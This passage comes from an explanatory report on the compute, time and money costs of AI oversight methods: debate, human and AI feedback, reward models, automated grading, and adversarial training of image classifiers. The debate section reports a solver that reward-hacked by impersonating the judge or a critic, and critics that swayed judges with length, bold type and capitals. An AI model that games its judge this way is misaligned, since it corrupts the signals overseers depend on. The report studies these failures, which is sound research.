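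Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers. It also kept accuracy near its peak, while the judge-only baseline got worse with further training. The baseline solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking). About 30 per cent of the way through training, some 90 per cent of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising as its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts matched the true answers less and less. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

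The difference in peak accuracy is small and is based on three baseline runs and four debate runs. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9 per cent probability that debate has the higher peak, but warn that this figure is overconfident because attempts at the same problem are not independent.

### Counting the extra work

The baseline also uses eight judge calls per attempt, so these calls count as overhead only when debate is compared with training on true answers, which needs no judge.

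The critic's turn adds little to each step. For every problem, the system picks one turn at random, samples several responses there and trains the model only on those. If it samples eight, a problem that trains the solver needs eight solutions and a critique of each, while a problem that trains the critic needs one solution and eight critiques of it. For one problem of each kind, the model writes 25 responses and trains on 16, while the baseline writes 16 and trains on all of them.

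Each response that the model trains on takes about five forward passes, and each of the others takes one. If a critique and its private reasoning are as long as a solution, the two problems take 89 passes with debate and 80 without. A debate step therefore takes about 1.11 times as much compute as a step without debate, before counting the judge.

But only half of those responses are solutions, so for each solution the model trains on, debate takes about 2.2 times as much compute as the baseline.

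Kenton and colleagues also cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a quarter of its usual value to keep two-player training stable. They say debate needs more steps to reach its peak, but they report progress only as a percentage of the run, so their results don't show how many times more. As an illustration, if the solver's progress were proportional to the learning rate and to the number of solutions it trains on, debate would need 4 × 2 = 8 times as many steps and about 8.9 times as much compute.

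Debate's reported accuracy levelled off about 40 per cent of the way through the run. If debate needed eight times as many steps as the baseline, as in the illustration, a baseline run of the same length would have levelled off after about 5 per cent. The true multiplier may be lower, since a smaller learning rate does not always slow progress proportionally, and practice at finding mistakes may make the model a better solver. It may be higher if the two roles interfere with each other's learning, which Kenton and colleagues list as a possible drawback of sharing parameters. Giving each role its own copy would remove the interference but double the memory needed.

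The slower learning also makes judge quality harder to compare. At any given step, the debate solver has had less training than the baseline solver and so less opportunity to learn to fool the judge, which may explain some of the judge's apparent stability. The higher peak is better evidence for debate because it does not depend on how fast each run reached it.

Debates also take longer than single answers, because the critic can't start until the solver has finished. If each takes ten minutes, an attempt reaches the judge after 20 minutes. The judge's eight votes can run in parallel. In a system that overlaps generation and training, the model that produced the attempts would be about twice as out of date by the time they are used for training.

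The extra compute and time are needed only during training. At deployment, only the solver's first answer is kept, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper.

### Keeping the players in balance

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic exploited the judge's preference for long text by writing longer and longer critiques. It won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. If the critic always wins, good and bad solutions earn the same reward, so the solver has nothing to learn from. Kenton and Brown-Cohen attribute the problem to the order of play, because the critic can tailor its attack to a solution it has already seen, while the solver has to prepare for any attack.

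Word limits stopped the collapse, but a critic with 150 words may not have room to explain a subtle error. Even with the limits, critics used bold type and capital letters to pressure the judge, and complained about ambiguous wording in the problems.

Finding a workable word limit takes extra runs. Results were similar at 50, 100 and 150 words, so the exact limit seems to matter little within that range, but a new judge or kind of task may need a different range. If three pilot runs each fail after a fifth of the full length, together they use 60 per cent as much compute as the final run, and running them one after another lengthens the schedule by the same proportion. The collapse was easy to see in mathematics, where the researchers could measure accuracy. On tasks without known answers, a developer might have to rely on indirect signs, such as a critic that wins nearly every time.

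Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems, in which a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model debated before a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose there too, but the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. The experiment's estimated cost was $2.50 per training step, or $250 for a run of 100 steps. Each step consisted of 512 debates, each with six pieces of text of up to 768 tokens, including private reasoning.

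A step that generated and trained only the solver's first answer would have cost about $0.60 by the same arithmetic, so debate cost about four times as much per step. That multiple is higher than in Google DeepMind's experiment because this design trains both players on every debate, which makes each step larger. Google DeepMind kept the step the same size and gave half of it to the critic, so more of its overhead came from extra steps.

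Rewards that follow the theory may not remove the need for tuning. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train language models in prover–estimator debate on reasoning tasks with long texts and checkable answers. Although they matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, they describe the result as a case of misaligned incentives.

### Does the critic need training?

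If a fixed critic worked as well as a trained one, most of the overhead would disappear. The whole batch could train the solver, and the learning rate might not need to be cut. Each solution would still need one critique, so an attempt would take six forward passes instead of five, or 1.2 times as many.

The research group Arcadia Alignment found some support for this in 2026 with a method that imitates training without updating any model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a weaker model scored the results. The group then calculated how accurate the solver would be if it always picked the best-scoring of several solutions, with and without the critic also picking its most damaging critique. Adding a critic helped on programming problems and on proofs in the formal language Lean, where solvers without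 one had learned to fool the judge. Letting the critic pick the best of ten critiques made almost no further difference.

Kenton and colleagues got the opposite result in preliminary experiments, where training against a fixed critic did no better than the baseline or did worse. Wu (2026) also found in *RLAC* that critics that keep learning work better than fixed ones on tasks such as writing factual text and code.

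The length of training may explain the disagreement. Arcadia Alignment's method optimises the answers to one question at a time, so it can't reproduce a solver that learns a trick for fooling the critic on every question. The group suggests that a stronger critic might matter only once the solver starts to exploit the fixed one. If so, a fixed critic would be a reasonable way to save compute in short runs but risky in long ones. The evidence is thin, since Arcadia Alignment's main results cover 28 questions and would not reveal small benefits.

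Training the critic may also have diminishing returns if the judge is hard to persuade. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues kept the solver fixed and rewarded the critic according to the true answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth.

A second player can sometimes save compute. Wu found that training the generator and critic together reduced the number of verifications needed and gave better results than checking everything. If an answer makes 50 factual claims and each takes one call to check, checking them all takes 50 calls. A critic can instead use one call to pick out the most doubtful claim and one to check it. The saving depends on the critic picking well, which it is trained to do.

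### One critique or several rounds

Most of the benefit of a debate may come from the first critique. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* without training any model. A strong model proposed an answer to a programming problem or an ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzle, a copy of that model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The judge's score was its macro-F1, which averages its performance on correct and incorrect answers, with 1 as a perfect score.

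The table gives the scores and the price per answer for a judge that reads only the answer, one that also reads a single critique, and one that reads a full debate with rebuttals. The prices don't include the cost of writing the original answer.

| Debater and judge | Score: answer only | Score: one critique | Score: full debate | Price: answer only | Price: one critique | Price: full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
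| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, code | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.83 | $0.016 | $0.021 | $0.059 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, puzzles | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.91 | $0.06 | $0.13 | $0.49 |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5, puzzles | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 | $0.43 | $0.76 | $1.55 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, code | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.79 | $0.001 | $0.002 | $0.003 |

In the first three pairings, one critique multiplied the price of a judgment by 1.3 to 2.2 and raised the score by 0.14 to 0.19. Adding rebuttals brought the price to 3.6 to 8.2 times the original and barely changed the score. A full debate took roughly three to four times as long as a judgment of the answer alone. These multipliers apply only to grading, which may be a small part of a training run's compute.

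Using the same compute on the baseline did not help as much. When Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two independent solvers, each defending its own answer, the score on code rose only from 0.70 to 0.72 for the larger Qwen pair and fell for the smaller one. Replacing the 35-billion-parameter judge with the 122-billion-parameter model raised the judge's score without a critic from 0.66 to 0.80, while its score with one critique stayed at 0.85. A developer with a stronger judge it can trust may therefore get most of debate's benefit without a critic.

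In a June update to *When does debate help a weak judge?* that added mathematics, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report that debate helped in five of eight comparisons with a baseline in which the solver argues for its own answer. Such arguments can mislead a judge, and a judge that saw only the answer sometimes did better. Compared with showing the judge only the answer, which is simpler and takes less compute, full debate was clearly better in only four of the eight.

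Rebuttals helped in training with a weak judge but gave no advantage with a stronger one. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. This judge stayed accurate longest when the solver could answer the critique, for less time with the critique alone, and for the least time with no critic. With the weakened judge and a rebuttal, the solver reached almost the same accuracy as it had with the stronger judge and no rebuttal.

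The extra turn transfers work from the judge to the debaters. It also takes training time away from the solver's first answer, since the system picks the turn to train at random. Under the same assumptions as before, and leaving out the judge and any change in the learning rate, the compute per first answer trained grows quickly:

| Turns in the debate | Share of training on first answers | Compute per first answer, relative to the baseline |
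|---|---|---|
| 1 (no critic) | all | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 7.3 |
| 9 | 1/9 | 17.1 |

If debates need more turns as the policy becomes more capable relative to the judge, the overhead rises too. With this way of choosing turns, it grows roughly with the square of the number of turns when debates are long. A developer could slow this growth by always giving half of the training to first answers. Nine turns would then take about 4.4 times the baseline's compute, but each later turn would get only about 6 per cent of the training.

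Nobody can yet say how fast the number of turns would have to grow. Kenton and colleagues tested only two strengths of judge and at most three turns, which is too little to fit a trend. Extra turns do not always help. In Arcadia Alignment's tests, a rebuttal improved accuracy on programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs, where extra reasoning by the solver worked better than debate. A judge can also be too weak to benefit from any number of turns. Elasky and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter judge checked the solution for itself in 61 to 67 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in 25 to 53 per cent with one, as it more often summarised the arguments than tested them.

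Measuring the effect of extra turns is expensive. Arcadia Alignment's method took about 52,500 calls to the debating model per question, which cost around $500, and the number of calls grows exponentially with the number of turns. Training takes fewer calls because it follows only a few of the possible lines of play per problem.

### Comparing debate with a baseline that fools its judge

In Google DeepMind's experiment, debate peaked at 74.7 per cent and the baseline at 72.6 per cent. The overhead multiplier is undefined at 74.7 per cent because the baseline never got there, but the two can be compared at 72.6 per cent. Dividing the steps to debate's peak by the steps to the baseline's peak would overstate the overhead, because debate passed 72.6 per cent before peaking.

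The baseline's peak is also hard to use. A developer who can't measure accuracy doesn't know when to stop training, and the rising reward is a reason to continue. Stopping late wastes compute and produces a worse model. Some of the baseline's apparent savings in compute also come from the solver learning to fool the judge. As it did, the judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, so eight judgments fell from 24,000 words to 4,000.

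This argument is strongest when nobody can check the answers. If people can check a sample, they could stop training the baseline near its peak. To notice a fall of two percentage points, they would need to check about 4,000 answers at each of two checkpoints, which may still take less effort than debate training. The baseline might also improve with a stronger judge, as it did in Elasky and colleagues' tests. Kenton and colleagues tried two other changes that need little extra compute, having the judge choose between two solutions and making the solver write in short numbered steps, but both did worse than the baseline.

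When a program can check every answer, debate adds overhead and has no advantage. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 per cent without a critic or a judge, and debate levelled off below that.

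## Human judgment as the limit on calendar time

Most of the debate experiments used AI judges, and a developer can run thousands of copies of a judge at once. When people do the judging, the schedule depends on judgment throughput, the number of judgments they can make in a day. The time needed to collect a set of judgments is

days = judgments × minutes each ÷ (raters × working minutes a day)

Fifty raters who work six hours a day and spend five minutes on each judgment make 3,600 judgments a day. They would finish 20,000 in less than six working days, but ten million would take them 2,778 working days, or more than ten years of five-day weeks.

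At the same rate, the human work in some of the training schemes would take:

| What people judge or answer | Number | Time for 50 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Expert calls for the shortest-path task in the 2018 amplification experiments | 24,000 | 7 days |
| Comparisons in OpenAI's early human-feedback run | 50,000 | 14 days |
| Every training episode in that run | 300,000 | 83 days |
| Comparisons for 156 helper tasks in recursive reward modelling, with no transfer between tasks | 7.8 million | 5.9 years |

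The five minutes per judgment is an assumption. People in Wen and colleagues' experiments took 14 to 15 minutes, which would roughly triple every time in the table. Debate could keep each judgment short, because in theory the amount a judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the task's size, but it does not reduce the number of debates people have to judge. The formula also applies to human red-teamers, who write attacks for adversarial training.

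### Why more raters only help up to a point

A developer can hire far more than 50 people. Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data, says that about 30,000 of them work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature article. If they all worked six hours a day at five minutes per judgment, they would finish ten million judgments in under five days. But they have different specialities, so only some of them could judge a specialised task such as a legal brief.

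Experts in a particular field are scarcer, so they are paid more. Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for lawyers in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), while the copywriting job in the Chinese article started at $45. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for Epoch AI about the tasks that laboratories buy for reinforcement learning. One founder, however, told them that "finding the experts isn't that hard" and that the bottleneck was managing them and controlling quality. Another interviewee worried that contractors might secretly use language models to do the work.

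If three raters judge every item to check quality, 20,000 items take 17 days instead of six. A single judgment is often unreliable even on ordinary tasks. In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), two people compared the same 50 pairs of chatbot answers and the same 50 pairs of summaries. They agreed on 80 per cent of the answer pairs and 60 per cent of the summary pairs, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance.

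Developers also revise instructions as they find out what raters misunderstand. If a developer revises them after collecting 10,000 of 20,000 judgments and has to discard those 10,000, it needs to collect 30,000 in all.

The model changes during training too, so the developer collects judgments in rounds, and each round takes some time that does not depend on the number of raters:

days = judgments × minutes each ÷ (raters × working minutes a day) + rounds × fixed days per round

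Suppose a run needs 20,000 judgments in ten rounds, and each round takes one day to brief the raters and one day to check their work. Briefing and checking take 20 days however many raters there are, so the total is about 26 days with 50 raters and still about 21 with 500. The developer can keep training while the raters work, but then the judgments are out of date when they arrive.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game Pong. When they collected all the human judgments at the start instead of throughout training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

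### Learned reward models

That 2017 paper is also the best-known early demonstration that a reward model saves human time. Human raters chose the better of two short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the reward model learned from their choices. The raters judged less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the experiments with human raters took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. The tasks were controlling simulated robots and playing Atari games, where a rater could compare two clips in a few seconds.

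In OpenAI's early run, a reward model would have cut the time for 50 raters from 83 days to 14. If the reward model stays accurate, training for a hundred times as many episodes takes no more human time. But longer training gives the agent more chances to find the reward model's mistakes, so the number of judgments needed is likely to rise somewhat.

### Asking only about uncertain cases

Asking people only about cases where the model is unsure can also save time, an idea associated with Christiano's essay *Efficient feedback*. Hubinger cited the essay for ways to learn more from fewer examples, and said that amplification's training competitiveness depends partly on them. With such techniques, he expected imitating human language to be competitive for work that is mostly thinking, such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control.

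Suppose a model makes ten million attempts and is unsure about 2 per cent of them. Judging only those would take 50 raters 56 days, while judging all ten million would take seven and a half years. This method misses errors the model is confident about, and a model that has learned to exploit its reward may be very confident. Judging a random 1 per cent of the other attempts to check for such errors would add another 27 days.

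The evidence for this method is mixed. In the 2017 experiments, choosing the clips on which several reward models disagreed most worked worse in some tasks than choosing clips at random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* calls this measure of uncertainty crude, so a better measure might improve the results.

Selection may also save less money than replacing the raters. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) gives the price of labels for training a program to detect hate speech in TikTok comments:

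| Who labels | All 3,800 comments | 530 selected comments |
|---|---|---|
| People | $316 | $44 |
| GPT-5.2 | $4.10 | $0.57 |

Having GPT-5.2 label every comment cost about a tenth as much as having people label the selected ones. The comments were short, and people paid £9 an hour could label each one in seconds. An expert's judgment of a research report would cost far more, so selecting cases would save more money there, but an AI judge would also be harder to trust.

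### AI feedback instead of human feedback

AI feedback removes most of the human time because a model compares the answers, while people only write its instructions and check a sample of its work. Banerjee and colleagues tested whether it also gives better results for the same money. They trained each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters once on human preferences and once on preferences from a 32-billion-parameter judge. They estimated that a human judgment costs $1.30 and that a synthetic pair, including the text and the judgment, costs one to two cents.

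With AI feedback, the models made most of their progress within the first few hundred dollars of spending, then stopped improving or got slightly worse. At budgets up to $1,000, human data never did better. At $13,000, which buys 10,000 human judgments, human data overtook AI feedback on helpfulness for two of the three models, but it never caught up on summarisation. The Llama model's summaries were preferred to the reference summaries at most 72 per cent of the time with AI feedback and 59 per cent with human feedback. Mixing the two kinds of data generally did worse than using the better one alone.

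AI and human judges differ even more in throughput than in price. To reduce noise, the AI judge compared each pair 32 times and took the majority answer, which required about 3.4 million judgments for the helpfulness data. Fifty people spending five minutes on each judgment would need more than two and a half years to make that many, or 29 days if they judged each pair once.

Two features of the experiment favour AI feedback. First, the final scorer was also a language model and may share some of the AI judge's preferences, although it agreed with the two human raters about as often as they agreed with each other. Second, the judge was much larger than the models it trained, whereas oversight schemes are meant for judges weaker than the model in training.

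### Do AI judges benefit from debate as people do?

If debate improves human judgment but not the judgment of weaker AI models, a developer cannot simply replace human judges with those models. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each pair, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of at most 100 words.

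The human part of the study had 507 participants. Judges chose a statement, read the debate and chose again. About half began with a false general belief about the subject, so the experiment could detect both corrections and new mistakes. In a comparison set-up called consultancy, other participants questioned a single copy of the model that argued for one statement.

Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, a statistically significant gain. Consultancy, which uses a single adviser, made no real difference, with accuracy at 51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after. This supports debate over consultancy, but 57.6 per cent is not much better than guessing. If judges' errors were independent, a panel would need more than 100 judges for its majority to be right 95 per cent of the time.

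Smaller panels helped to some extent. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's votes and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy further. Keeping only judgments that met a confidence threshold of 85 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61.3 to 75 per cent in the combined data, but only 27.6 per cent of judgments met it. Collecting 20,000 such judgments would mean asking for about 72,000, which would take 50 raters 20 days instead of six.

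The results for AI judges were mixed, and the paper's title overstates them. Carro and colleagues tested each model both with its own knowledge and after instructing it to hold a true or false belief about the subject. The table gives accuracy before and after the debate.

| AI judge | With its own knowledge | With an assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
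| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |

The three statistically significant changes are all improvements: GPT-5.2 with its own knowledge, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with assigned beliefs. Much smaller models did worse. With its own knowledge, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, about chance level.

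AI judges using their own knowledge were more accurate than people, with or without a debate. They probably knew the facts from their training data and so had little to gain from debate, which makes the study a weak test of replacing people on questions that nobody has answered yet. The study assigned the models beliefs to create room for correction, but its instructions also told them to argue from an assigned perspective and to change their minds for good reasons, and some may have treated this as role-play. Carro and colleagues also acknowledge that the larger AI judges were not much weaker than the debaters, and that the questions did not require long chains of reasoning.

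The study involved no training, so it does not contradict Kenton and colleagues' result that a critic kept a weaker AI judge reliable for longer during training on mathematics. In mathematics, a critic can point to a wrong step that the judge can check for itself, but in a debate about an unfamiliar fact, the judge often has to decide which side to believe. A developer who wants to use AI judges would therefore need to test them on the kind of task they will judge. That takes relatively few human judgments, since about 2,400 carefully checked answers are enough to measure a judge's accuracy to within two percentage points. Checking that many is less than a day's work for 50 raters at five minutes per answer.

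### Rewards that a program can check

If a program can grade the work, people only have to build each task and its grader, however many attempts the model makes. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assume that a model makes 64 attempts at a task in each training run and that the developer uses the task in five runs. Judging all 320 attempts at five minutes each would take a person about 27 hours. Automated grading saves human time if an expert can build the task and its grader in less time than that.

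Building tasks is slow, but experts can do it before the final training run starts. If 10,000 tasks take ten hours each, 50 experts working six hours a day need 333 days, and 500 experts need 33. The run then avoids the fixed delay of waiting for judgments in every round.

People have to keep building tasks as the model improves, because a model learns from a task only if some of its attempts succeed and others fail. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted models to succeed in at least 2 to 3 per cent of attempts, and one suggested discarding a task once the success rate reached about 70 per cent. They also said that models find ways to fool the grader, so builders revise a grader many times before it is reliable.

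A program can run code to see whether it works, but many kinds of work, such as financial analysis and advertising, have no objective test of quality. For these, AI companies pay professionals to write detailed criteria, and a language model can then grade attempts against them. Like automated tests, this saves human time, but it is a form of AI feedback and depends on the reliability of the AI grader.

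### What human data costs compared with compute

Estimates of the cost of human data range from a few per cent of the cost of compute to more than a hundred times as much, mainly because they include different things.

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang compared the total 2024 revenue of the main data-labelling companies with the compute cost of that year's best-known models, and found that labelling cost about 3.1 times as much. However, they counted compute only for each model's final training run, which leaves out experiments and failed runs, while the revenues include data for every purpose and every customer. The ratios are even higher for their two examples of individual models. For one of them, MiniMax-M1, reinforcement learning used about $500,000 of compute, and they estimate that 140,000 examples at $100 each would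 have cost $14 million. The $100 price is their assumption, and the developer may have obtained many of the examples for less.

Companies' total budgets give much lower ratios. OpenAI forecast spending $500 million on training data in 2026, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. That figure may include licences for existing text. OpenAI's spending on training could reach $19 billion that year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. Data would then cost less than 3 per cent as much as training.

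Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion over a year on environments for reinforcement learning, according to a press report that Barber and Denain cite. That is about a quarter of the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI estimates the company spent on training compute in 2025. This ratio is probably too high, because the $1 billion was for a later period, when Anthropic's compute spending had risen steeply. That spending reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, including compute for serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

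Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 per cent of it from developers of AI models, and pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to its experts, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which cites The Information. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same six months, according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026). Mercor's AI customers together therefore paid it about 6 per cent as much as Anthropic alone spent on compute and infrastructure. Total spending on human data is higher, because Mercor has several large competitors.

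| Comparison | Human data | Compute | Data as a multiple of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Kang's industry total, 2024 | labelling companies' revenue | final training runs only | 3.1 |
| MiniMax-M1, reinforcement learning | $14 million (estimate) | $0.5 million | 28 |
| OpenAI, 2026 forecasts | $0.5 billion | $19 billion | 0.03 |
| One reinforcement learning task | $200–2,000 | $2,400 | 0.08–0.8 |

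The last row combines the price range that Barber and Denain's interviewees gave with Erdil and colleagues' compute estimate, which assumes five runs of 64 attempts each, with 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million tokens. Erdil and colleagues, who run a company that sells such tasks, conclude that laboratories should spend thousands of dollars on each one to avoid wasting compute.

For a large developer, time is likely to be a tighter limit than money. Ten million five-minute judgments come to about 833,000 hours. At $45 an hour, they would cost $37.5 million. At a lawyer's rate of $400 an hour, they would cost $333 million, which is less than 2 per cent of OpenAI's forecast spending on training in 2026. But they would take about 560 lawyers a full year, working six hours a day for 250 days.

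## Adversarial training of image classifiers: a fixed cost per step, a growing cost per unit of robustness

Adversarial training of image classifiers takes almost no human judgment, because a program searches for the inputs that make the model fail and the correct labels already exist. Nearly all of the overhead is compute. In the most common set-up, each training step takes about nine times the compute of an ordinary step, and this multiple doesn't depend on the size of the model. But each further gain in robustness takes much more compute than the last, and on the best-studied dataset there may be a level of robustness that more compute can't exceed.

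That dataset, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats and trucks. ImageNet, the larger standard dataset, has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Searching for the worst input

Slight changes to an image's pixels can make an ordinary classifier fail completely. One ordinary network on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, classifies 94.8 per cent of CIFAR-10's test images correctly, but none of them after an attack that changes each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 levels of brightness. People usually don't notice changes that small.

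Adversarial training minimises the error on the worst allowed version of each image:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(δ ∈ S) L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y its label, θ the model's parameters, L the error and S the set of allowed changes δ. The inner maximum is the search for the change that most increases the error, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the changed images.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent:

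1. Start from a random change within the limit.
2. Run the model forward and backward to find out, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would increase the error.
3. Move every pixel a small fixed distance in the harmful direction.
4. Pull any pixel that has gone past the limit back to it.

The program repeats the last three steps, usually ten times. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100, so it may range from 92 to 108, and each repetition moves it by 2. If it starts at 95 and the harmful direction is always brighter, it reaches 107 after six repetitions, and the limit stops it at 108 on the seventh. Each repetition starts from the image that the previous one produced, so the repetitions for a single image have to run one after another.

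### Counting the compute in one training step

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, count one gradient for each attack step and one for the training step, so training with T attack steps takes T + 1 times the compute of standard training.

An attack step takes two forward-pass equivalents and an ordinary training step takes three, so the exact multiplier for T attack steps is (2T + 3)/3. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory list the 27 passes used by the common variant of adversarial training that also compares the model's outputs on the clean and attacked images.

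| Work in one step, with ten attack steps | Forward passes |
|---|---|
| Output on the clean image, which guides the attack | 1 |
| Ten attack steps | 20 |
| Outputs on the clean and attacked images, for the training objective | 2 |
| Backward pass through both | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

Reusing the first clean output would save one pass. For any number of attack steps, this variant's multiplier is (2T + 7)/3:

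| Attack steps | T + 1 rule | Exact count | Exact count, with the clean comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 8 | 5.7 | 7 |
| 10 | 11 | 7.7 | 9 |

In Shafahi and colleagues' comparison, training with seven attack steps took 6.9 times as long as ordinary training, which falls between the exact count and the T + 1 rule.

Model size cancels out of all these formulas, so the overhead per training step is a constant factor for a fixed number of attack steps.

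### Reusing gradients

In 2018, most laboratories lacked the compute for adversarial training on ImageNet. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, used 53 GPUs for about six days. They also tried asynchronous updates across machines, but the updates were out of date and the model converged poorly.

Shafahi and colleagues removed almost all of the overhead by using each backward pass to update both the model and the attack. The pass already carries the error signal back through every layer to update the parameters. Extending it to the pixels also gives the direction for an attack step, with almost no extra computation.

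This gives each image only one attack step per training step. To get several, the method trains on the same batch of images m times in a row and strengthens the attack each time. It also divides the number of passes through the dataset by m, so the total number of training steps doesn't change. On CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Training method | Minutes | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
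|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 780 | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| Reused gradients, m = 8 | 785 | 86.0% | 46.8% |
| Seven attack steps | 5,418 | 87.3% | 45.8% |

On ImageNet, the method took 8 GPU-days (four GPUs for two days), compared with about 318 for Kannan and colleagues. The two projects trained against different kinds of attack, so these figures compare how much compute they used, not how efficiently they produced robustness.

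Under RobustBench's stronger test, the reused-gradient model is less accurate than the original model trained with multi-step attacks, at 41.5 per cent under attack compared with 44.0 per cent. Soon afterwards, researchers also found that multi-step training does much better with a different learning-rate schedule and early stopping.

### Single-step attacks and catastrophic overfitting

Taking a single large attack step also saves compute. Models trained on the simplest single-step attack learn to resist only that attack, but starting the attack from a random change to the image, within the allowed limit, largely fixes this. Each training step then uses as much compute as five forward passes, or 1.7 times as much as an ordinary training step.

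Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that adversarial training with one attack step took about 2.3 times as long as ordinary training on CIFAR-10, compared with about 7.4 times as long for seven steps. They limited the total size of the change to an image instead of the change to each pixel. The single-step models did better against small changes, and the seven-step models against large ones.

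Single-step training can also fail suddenly. The model becomes more robust for many epochs (passes through the training data), and then its accuracy against strong attacks drops almost to zero within a few batches, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. According to *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (Li et al., 2020), this happens because the model changes during training so that the gradient at the starting point no longer points towards a change that would cause a misclassification. The single step then produces an image that the model classifies correctly, although a search with more steps would still find images that it misclassifies. Accuracy against the training attack therefore doesn't reveal the failure.

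Li and colleagues trained with single-step attacks and random starts 25 times, planning 100 epochs each time, and every run collapsed by epoch 70. Shorter runs often finish without collapsing, but the models are less robust. Runs that seemed to have avoided collapse had collapsed briefly and recovered within a few batches, which researchers had missed because they tested only once per epoch.

If single-step training collapses late, starting again with more attack steps can take more compute than using those steps from the beginning. Suppose a developer plans 100 epochs of single-step training, finds a collapse at epoch 70 and starts again with ten attack steps. The total is 0.7 × 1.7 + 7.7, or about 8.9 times the compute of ordinary training, compared with 7.7 for ten steps from the beginning.

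To fix this, Li and colleagues test the model against a strong attack every 20 batches. If its accuracy has fallen by more than ten percentage points, they train with ten attack steps until it recovers. Collapses are rare, so this extra training adds little compute, but the tests also take compute. If each test uses a ten-step attack on a full batch, testing takes 21 forward passes for every 100 spent on training, which raises the multiplier from 1.7 to 2.0.

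### Compute and wall-clock time on two and eight GPUs

The overhead in wall-clock time depends on how many chips the developer uses and which ordinary run is the baseline. Goodwin and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs with two GPUs and with eight. The GPU-hours below are the number of GPUs multiplied by the training time.

| Training method | Hours, 2 GPUs | Hours, 8 GPUs | GPU-hours, 2 GPUs | GPU-hours, 8 GPUs |
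|---|---|---|---|---|
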